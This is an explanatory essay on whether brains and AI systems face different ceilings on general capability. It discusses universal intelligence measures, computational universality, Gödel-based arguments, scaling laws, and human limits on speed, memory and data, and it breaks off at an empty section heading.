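# Do different kinds of minds face different ceilings on general capability?

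## What is a capability ceiling, and what could set one?

A capability ceiling is a level of performance that a system cannot pass under stated conditions. Researchers have proposed ceilings for brains, for particular AI designs and for all minds, on grounds ranging from mathematical theorems to the energy that computing requires. A kind of mind here means a class of problem-solving systems that share a design, such as human brains or today's large language models. If different kinds have different ceilings, one could keep improving after another had stopped.

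In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only imagine they are general. One of his examples was chess, at which cheap programs beat people. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He drew this practical lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all learners do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. But he argued that a general system's design would let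 it learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models both come close to this.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree partly about the word "general". In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun said that the word was what he disagreed with. Hassabis asks what a system could learn with unlimited time, memory and data, while LeCun asks how much of the space of all possible tasks a system could ever handle when those are finite. Hassabis's answer, "anything computable", is therefore compatible with LeCun's, "a tiny part". But they also disagree on substance, because *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that LeCun co-wrote, denies that humans are general in Hassabis's sense either.

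### Capable at what?

General capability means how well a system performs, or can learn to perform, across a wide range of tasks. Measuring it requires choosing the tasks and deciding how to combine the scores, and the second decision can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one program scores 90 and 10 on two tests and another scores 45 on both. The first program leads 50 to 45 by the ordinary average, but the second leads 45 to 30 by the geometric mean (multiply the two scores and take the square root).

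Real scores also depend on how they are averaged. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues graded language models on ten areas of human ability, including mathematics, working memory and speed, and averaged the grades. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that year, scored 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averaged the same ten grades differently. The geometric mean gave 16%, and the harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores, gave zero. Most of the drop comes from one area, long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled that score. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny positive value. With ten areas, a value a thousand times larger would have doubled the result. Fourati prefers the stricter averages because a system that cannot store memories is hardly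 general, even if it is good at mathematics. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what should count as general, and no test of GPT-5 could confirm it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment μ determines which observation and reward follow each action, and "computable" means that a computer could simulate it, including any randomness. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, while a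 long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the score depends mostly on simple environments and hardly at all on very complex ones. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it excels in only one environment, which is fairly complex, and is useless in all others.

This measure has a ceiling, which Legg and Hutter identified as the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score,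 for a version of the measure in which later rewards count less and less. Such an agent copies AIXI's first k actions from a lookup table. The table needs an entry for every history the agent might meet, so it grows exponentially with k, and no algorithm can fill it in for every k.

The weights are a bigger problem. K depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a difference of twenty bits changes it about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings of agents could shift, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine makes it score as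 close to the maximum as one likes. For doing nothing, the proof uses an environment that treats an agent normally until it first acts, then gives it zero reward forever. On a reference machine where this environment has a very short description, it gets nearly all the weight, so any agent that acts scores close to zero.

Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, and most people would agree, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet even with a sensible choice of machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments that take 100 bits or fewer. So even the most ambitious attempt at a neutral measure depends on someone's choice of weighting. A claim that some mind "tops out" at a certain level has no definite meaning until its author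 specifies the tasks and their weights.

### Four ceilings

It also has no definite meaning until the author says what the system is allowed to use.

Sometimes the task itself sets a limit that applies to any mind, however capable. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against another perfect player, no matter how much computing power it has. Predicting video is a less clear-cut example. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that nobody can predict the next frames pixel by pixel, because so many of the details are "just not in the input".

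A ceiling in principle is a limit that remains even when a system has unlimited time and memory. For example, no computable agent, however large, can reach AIXI's exact score.

Limits on time, memory and energy rule out far more. LeCun's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty-five allow about 3 × 10²³. A machine checking a billion tours a second would eventually find the shortest of these, but checking them all would take roughly ten million years. Faster hardware raises this kind of ceiling a little, and a better algorithm may raise it a lot, so it matters whether a claimed limit applies to every method or only to the obvious one.

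A training method can also set a ceiling, which may be far below what the same system could do with different training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found an unusually clear case in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a very small, two-layer transformer (the network design behind most language models, which relates all parts of its input to one another at once) to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. When they trained it on questions and answers alone, it got fewer than 1% of the products right.

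They then trained the same design with a method called implicit chain of thought. The early training examples show the working between the question and the answer, including partial products and running sums. Each later round removes more of the working, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remain. Like the network that failed, the finished network answers without writing any steps, but it got 100% right.

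The middle digits of a product are hard to learn because each depends on several pairs of digits and on whatever carries over from the columns to its right. Under ordinary training, the network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and then stopped improving. It had reached a point where small changes to its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) no longer made the middle digits more accurate. A network with 12 layers got stuck in the same way. The disappearing steps did work, and so did an extra training target that pushed the small network to keep track of the running sum.

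So 100% accuracy is possible on this task, and a two-layer network can hold a solution that needs no written working, but ordinary training left the network under 1%. Anyone who had tested only that network might have concluded that small transformers cannot multiply. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. Bai and colleagues write that scaling up does not help, and it didn't help their 12-layer network, but they also mention that another team fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to 95%. A large enough network, or one with enough data, may get close to 100% with ordinary training.

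Bai and colleagues describe their extra target as supplying an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. Both rules fit the four numbers, so a learner that answers 10 must already prefer simpler rules. Legg and Hutter built the same preference into their measure, as the term 2^(−K(μ)). A large part of the dispute over general learners is whether one bias can serve well across all the problems one cares about, or whether any design's bias will help on some problems and hurt on others.

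### Hard problems, in the technical sense

Arguments about what is possible in principle, or with given resources, use terms from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any other Turing machine's program. Legg and Hutter's reference machine is universal, and Hassabis invoked the same idea when he called brains and AI models "approximate Turing Machines".

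Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical as n grows. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" as quickly as P requires, given the right evidence. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone given such a tour can add up its legs. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but this remains unproved. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of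 memory bounded by a fixed power of n, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, much more.

These labels describe the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every input, so one family of difficult maps is enough to make the traveling salesman problem hard. The maps a delivery company meets on a typical day may be much easier, and the company will usually accept a tour slightly longer than the shortest. LeCun says that search "is intractable most of the time", which is a stronger claim than NP-hardness supports. He may be right about many problems, but showing this would take evidence about typical instances.

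### Reading a ceiling off a curve

The last tool comes from measurement. Researchers who train a series of language models of different sizes find that prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, and they fit a formula to it, known as a scaling law. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated by the fit. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grow, but both shrink slowly. If α is 0.3, for example, halving the second term takes about ten times as many parameters. E, usually called the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain, according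 to the fit, with unlimited parameters and data.

If a developer keeps N fixed and adds data indefinitely, the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, which is a ceiling for networks of that size. E seems to reflect a limit set by the task, since people's next words are partly unpredictable, but it could also include limits of the particular design and training method that produced the data points. If transformers couldn't detect some pattern in text that another design could, the extra loss would be included in their fitted E, and nobody could distinguish it from the real randomness of language until someone trained the other design and got a lower value. E is also an extrapolation to sizes that nobody has built, and it measures only prediction error, so researchers have to find out separately how a given drop in loss affects skill at mathematics or planning.

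The uncertainty about E is one instance of a wider confusion between whether a limit exists and whether it differs for different kinds of mind. LeCun holds views on both. In a conversation he published with Manyika, he says "There can never be a completely general intelligence" and gives the no-free-lunch theorems as his reason. If the argument works, it applies to brains and machines alike. He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He expects that language models of the present design will not reach that level. That last belief is about one kind of mind and may well be correct, but a theorem about all learners cannot support it, because the same theorem would apply to whatever design LeCun would replace them with.

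## Does universal computation put every mind under the same ceiling?

When Hassabis called brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, he was drawing on an argument that is much older than language models. Its conclusion is that all sufficiently flexible minds can, in principle, compute exactly the same things. It runs roughly like this:

1. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory.
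2. Some program reproduces whatever a brain does, and some program reproduces whatever an AI system does.
3. A person with enough paper can act as a universal machine, and so can an AI system with enough external memory.

If all this is true, a person and an AI could each run the other's program, so both can compute the same things.

Turing proved the first premise. The third is nearly true by definition for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, logicians call a method "effective" only if it has finitely many exact instructions, ends after finitely many steps, and could in principle be carried out by a human. The Church-Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can do whatever an effective method can do. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who follows rules on paper, so we would expect a careful clerk to be able to imitate it.

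Showing that AI systems are computationally universal takes more argument. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads text of limited length is only a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of possible states, so it can't solve problems that require more. The same is true of a brain without paper. Schuurmans therefore gave a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an external memory that it could read from and write to. With a suitable set of prompts and no change to its weights, the model exactly simulated a universal Turing machine. This setup relied partly on ordinary software that parsed the model's output. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proved the same result without that software, for a model that writes and rereads unlimited intermediate text.

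The second premise is trivial for AI systems, which are already programs. For brains, it is a claim about physics. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, defends it in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website. He argues that a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything a physical object does, to any desired precision, given enough time and memory. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the premise depends entirely on the physics behind it. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), a podcast interview, Deutsch says that computers are universal according to the best physics we know, but that this physics could be wrong.

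### People as universal explainers

Deutsch concludes from this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that "human brains can think anything that AGIs [artificial general intelligences] can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, which he says technology can equalise. He therefore calls it a fallacy to worry, as some people do, that AGIs could think so well that humans would be like insects beside them.

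His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* goes further and describes people as "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it lacks something that no amount of automation could make up for, then Rees's view amounts to claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch equates with believing in the supernatural.

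The second half of this seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a thing can have a good explanation that one kind of mind cannot find. To rule that out, Deutsch has to assume that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing and that humans acquired it in a single jump. He believes this, but in the book he presents it partly as a guess and admits that intermediate levels are conceivable.

Being a universal computer isn't enough to make something an explainer, because very simple machines are universal without being explainers. The Turing machine that Schuurmans's model simulated has 15 internal states and two tape symbols, so its complete table of rules has at most 30 entries. With a long enough tape, that table can compute everything that Einstein could with a notebook.

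### Running another mind by hand

The limits set aside by "subject only to speed and memory" can also be very large. Flan-U-PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and a network of this type does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it produces, or about 10¹² operations. A person doing one operation every 10 seconds with pencil and paper, without sleeping, would need about 300,000 years to produce one token and about 150 million years to produce an answer of 500 tokens. They would also need more than a billion pages to write out the parameters, at 500 to a page.

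Deutsch would say that the person should use a computer. A person with a computer running the AI can do whatever the AI can, but that only makes the AI equal to a team that includes the AI. We learn very little from this about what the person adds.

A clerk doing the sums by hand would not need to understand them either. If the model were writing a proof in Hungarian, the clerk could get every digit right without knowing any Hungarian or any mathematics beyond arithmetic. The philosopher John Searle used a similar story, called the Chinese room, to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. One can doubt his conclusion and still accept that the clerk doesn't understand the proof. Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I". Einstein's pencil helped because he could read what he had written and think further with it. Nobody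 could do that with a trillion multiplications, although a person might learn a good deal from the finished proof.

Two machines that compute exactly the same functions could also differ in speed by more than any realistic hardware upgrade would make up. For example, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate some quantum computations.

### Finding the program

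The clerk already has a program to run. Finding one is usually the hard part, but there is a general method for that too.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised this search for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002) explains how it works in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs, stopping at the first correct answer. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so shorter programs get more. In the simplest variant, the first program on a list runs on every second step, the second program on every second step of those left over, and so on, giving the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The twentieth program gets about one step in a million.

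If some l-bit program can solve the problem and check its answer in time T, Levin's search solves it in at most about 2ˡ × T. The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so theorists count the search as being as fast as the best program. But the factor is too large for the search to be practical. If a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text, could solve the problem in a microsecond, the search might need 40 million billion years.

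Hutter's own algorithm gets rid of the multiplying factor, or nearly, and works for any problem that someone can state exactly. It spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within some time bound. Another tenth goes on calculating these bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% on running the program with the lowest bound so far. For every program p that provably solves the problem, the total time on input x is at most

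5·t(x) + d·τ(x) + c.

Here t(x) is the proven bound on p's running time, and τ(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, which is usually small. The numbers c and d depend on p but not on x. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the schoolbook method and some multiple of n^2.81 by a faster one. Given only the schoolbook method as a definition of the task, Hutter's algorithm would, on large enough matrices, take at most about five times as long as the faster method. The same factor would apply to any still faster method not yet discovered, provided that a proof of its correctness and speed exists.

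On exactly stated problems, one fixed program takes at most about five times as long as any provably correct alternative, once the inputs are large enough. This is a very strong argument that minds share a ceiling in principle. But the constant c grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c already exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps, and Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

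Almost everything that distinguishes one real mind from another is inside the constant. A trained mathematician doesn't start from the beginning of a list of all proofs, because evolution, schooling and other people's work have already done much of the searching. Training does something similar for a neural network. Two minds with the same theoretical reach may therefore benefit from very different amounts of prior search.

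### Must a good predictor be complicated?

Hutter notes that his algorithm is no help with problems that aren't exactly specified. Much of what minds do is predict what comes next from what came before, without anyone specifying the problem. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that short programs have a ceiling on this task, even with unlimited time and data.

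In Legg's setting, a predictor reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. For any predictor, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step by making each digit the opposite of its guess. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor's own code with a short instruction to flip the guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

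It follows that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence constructed to make its predictions fail would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits is enough. This is a ceiling in principle, and it can differ between minds. But it depends on how much information a predictor contains, and neurons have no advantage over silicon in that respect.

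It is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor will eventually learn every sequence whose first n digits some program can write out in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. Sequences that require a complicated predictor take so many steps to generate that no computer could keep producing them for long, so it's doubtful that anyone will ever need to predict one.

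The short predictor is far too slow to use in practice, though. To guess the digit after the first hundred, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, possibly more than 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg's definition also leaves out how many mistakes a predictor makes before it starts predicting correctly, and that number may matter most for a real learner.

Another of Legg's theorems shows that, above some level of complexity, no one can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He puts this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. Legg expects that developing very general predictors will at some point have to become mainly a matter of experiment.

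### Gödel and the claim that people exceed machines

Legg defeats a predictor with something built from the predictor itself. Kurt Gödel used a related trick in 1931, and some philosophers and physicists have taken his result to show that human minds can do things that no machine can.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. A sound system proves only true sentences, so it cannot prove this one, and the sentence is therefore true.

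Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He reasoned that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, so any machine that is consistent and can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true. Adding that sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

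But people can see that the Gödel sentence is true only if they know that the system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. People can safely conclude only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that as well. If the human mind is a formal system, Gödel's second theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives Lucas's reply that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. That may be so, but the beliefs that remain could still be inconsistent, and a machine could be built to correct its mistakes too.

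The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a different objection. Even if the mind is a machine, its program may be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help with this. C. H. Whiteley turned Lucas's argument against him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everybody else can see that it's true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, and few would conclude from this that he had a lower kind of mind than his readers.

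The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning, and that I know my reasoning is sound. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, although by assumption F′ captures everything I know. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, objected to the assumption that one can know one's own reasoning is sound, arguing that it leads to a contradiction by itself. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a historical reason to doubt it. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody exposed the error in it until 1890. Penrose answers that only "unassailable" truths count, but his critics find that word too vague to support the argument.

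In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) uses general theorems to argue that Lucas's position is inconsistent, which goes beyond objecting to single steps in his argument. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately favoured the first option, but Gödel's theorems leave both open. If the second is true, the unsolvable problems are a ceiling for people as much as for machines.

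### Truths that are closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn also thinks that kinds of minds differ in principle, but he applies the limit to people. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Monkeys can presumably never grasp what an electron is, and rats may be unable to grasp things that monkeys can. Because the human brain also evolved, McGinn sees no reason to expect that it can grasp everything.

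McGinn's main example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he argues that people will never grasp that property. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A full theory would also have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. He thinks nobody could understand that theory without grasping what the experience is like, which people cannot do. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is only suggestive evidence for his view.

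Deutsch's dilemma leaves out this possibility, since McGinn holds that there is an explanation and denies only that people can reach it. The simulation argument doesn't refute him either, because a person could in principle execute, step by step, the program of a mind that understood consciousness and still understand it no better than before.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, raise a different objection to the argument. They distinguish being unable to produce a true theory from being unable to feel that one has grasped it. Physicists, for example, can use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately and still be baffled by the idea of a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn's arguments are all about this kind of bafflement. To show that humans can't produce a true theory of consciousness,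 he would have to rule out all possible future science, which he doesn't try to do. They add that their objection only undermines McGinn's case for closure and doesn't show that the human mind has no cognitive limits.

I think that is about right, and it also weakens the comparison with monkeys. Unlike monkeys, people can follow written rules whose purpose they don't understand, so they can work with theories they can't grasp intuitively and check the predictions. It is harder to say whether people could also come up with every such theory, because a truth that human minds can't reach and one that is merely very hard to find would both look, for now, like unsolved problems.

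## Which limits of a brain do not bind a machine, and which bind both?

Even if all minds can compute the same things in principle, real ones differ in speed, memory, energy and experience. Brains evolved with slow parts that have to fit inside a skull, but engineers can build machines with other parts and more of them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster, according to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's guide to one of the book's chapters. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million.

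Faster parts don't make a mind proportionally faster. The brain's 100 trillion or so synapses (connections between neurons) all work at once, whereas a chip has to go through the connections of a large network in batches. Machines have a clearer advantage in size, because a developer can keep adding chips. A bigger brain would need even longer wires, and Michel Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* already puts the wiring in a single human brain at more than 100,000 kilometres. It argues that this architecture, along with the time signals take, limits what a brain can do.

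A brain can't use more energy than its body supplies, while a company can buy more electricity for its machines. Brains need far less power, though. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip uses several hundred and a large model needs many chips. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the small size of human working memory to the brain's energy budget, and *Artificial Stupidity* puts that size at seven items, plus or minus two. A transformer can draw on its whole input, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, although models don't use all of a long input equally well.

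### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that the human brain produces behaviour at only about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

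Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason people process so few bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits per second, and the record for binary digits at 5. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

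Zheng and Meister's headline figure is 10 bits per second, but their table includes 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, and *Vision* (2025) cites about 40 for recognising what one sees. The figures vary partly because estimates are lower when they assume that people can predict more of the text. Ten bits per second is probably right to within a factor of five, which hardly matters when the information rates of the senses and behaviour differ by a factor of 100 million.

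A more serious criticism is that the measure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. Angle works for a company that makes brain implants and has an interest in a high number. The calculation also treats every combination of positions as equally likely, but joints move smoothly and together, so the true figure must be lower. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that measurements of behaviour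 can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't limit how good decisions can be. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits. A chess program that thinks for a minute before each move has a throughput below 0.1 bits per second, and it may still beat every human player.

The rate may matter more for learning. Someone who took in 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the brain's synapses at up to 50 terabytes, so input probably limits how much people learn long before storage does. They found no convincing account of how unconscious learning could add much more.

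### Short lives, single brains

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) explains much of human thinking as a response to three limits. People have little time to learn, only one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

Limited time forces people to learn from few examples. They could not survive long if they had to see thousands of tigers to recognize one. People therefore need strong inductive biases, some of which evolution supplies. AI developers can often add training data instead. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to speak continuously for more than 5,000 years to produce the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

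Griffiths concludes that people divide problems into subgoals because their computation is limited, and that intelligence doesn't strictly require subgoals. The fastest human methods for the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves, with intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and their rules fit in a short booklet. Computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves for every arrangement, but these have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The cube can be solved without subgoals, but on much larger problems every real machine is short of computation too, so subgoals should help it.

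The third limit separates brains from machines most sharply. When a person dies, everything they learned and didn't pass on is lost, whereas a robot's data can go to its successors. Developers can make any number of exact copies of a trained network. Merging networks is harder. Many copies can learn from different data at the same time if they pool their updates as they go, but averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random values usually gives a useless network.

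### Who learns more from less?

Because humans have access to limited data, their brains have become good at learning from little of it, and they still do this better than machines. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The ratio is roughly 150,000, well above the "three to four orders of magnitude" the paper gives.

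In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). One of the 2025 winners learned by filling in hidden words, and the rule for choosing which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

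In 2026, models still needed many orders of magnitude more words than a child does before they became useful. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, these models improved at an acceptable rate on grammar, but they gained less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

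Counting only words somewhat overstates how efficiently the brain learns, because children also see, touch and try things out, and they start with whatever evolution has built in. Griffiths compares evolution to pretraining on a larger data set. But that inheritance has to fit into the genome, which by Zheng and Meister's calculation holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. A fairer comparison might be between an adult and a trained model, since both can often learn a new task from a handful of examples.

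Needing more data is a disadvantage, but it becomes a ceiling only where data is scarce. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology as fields of this kind.

### Chess at three minutes a move

LeCun, quoted in The Decoder, says people are bad at chess because of "the speed of tree exploration" and the memory it requires. The tree consists of a player's possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. With 30 possible moves at every turn, there are 729 million possible sequences over six turns. Zheng and Meister say grandmasters consider sequences one at a time.

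Strong chess programs' main advantage over people is speed, and LeCun puts too much weight on memory. He says that people lack the memory for "breadth-first" search, which examines all moves at one depth before going deeper. But most strong chess programs follow one line to its end and then back up, which takes much less memory.

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, the highest any human has reached, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. At these ratings, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against one of these programs. The comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come from games against one another.

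Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Before their paper appeared, Hassabis replied to LeCun's podcast remarks, granting that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide, but he found it amazing that people could invent chess at all. Both views can be right. The ratings show that human brains have a lower ceiling than machines in chess at a few minutes per move, though not in principle.

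The ceiling for a given amount of computing also depends on the method. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A modern program on a laptop examines fewer and is far stronger, because it evaluates positions more accurately and spends less time on bad moves.

Chess may not leave much more room for improvement. The best programs usually draw against each other from the normal starting position. Nobody has solved chess as people have solved noughts and crosses or checkers, which is Roman Yampolskiy's example in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) of a game that can't be played any better. Chess also suits machines unusually well, since a program can try out millions of moves exactly and in almost no time. Neither human surgeons and diplomats nor AI systems doing the same jobs can test their choices that way.

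### Faster, more numerous or better

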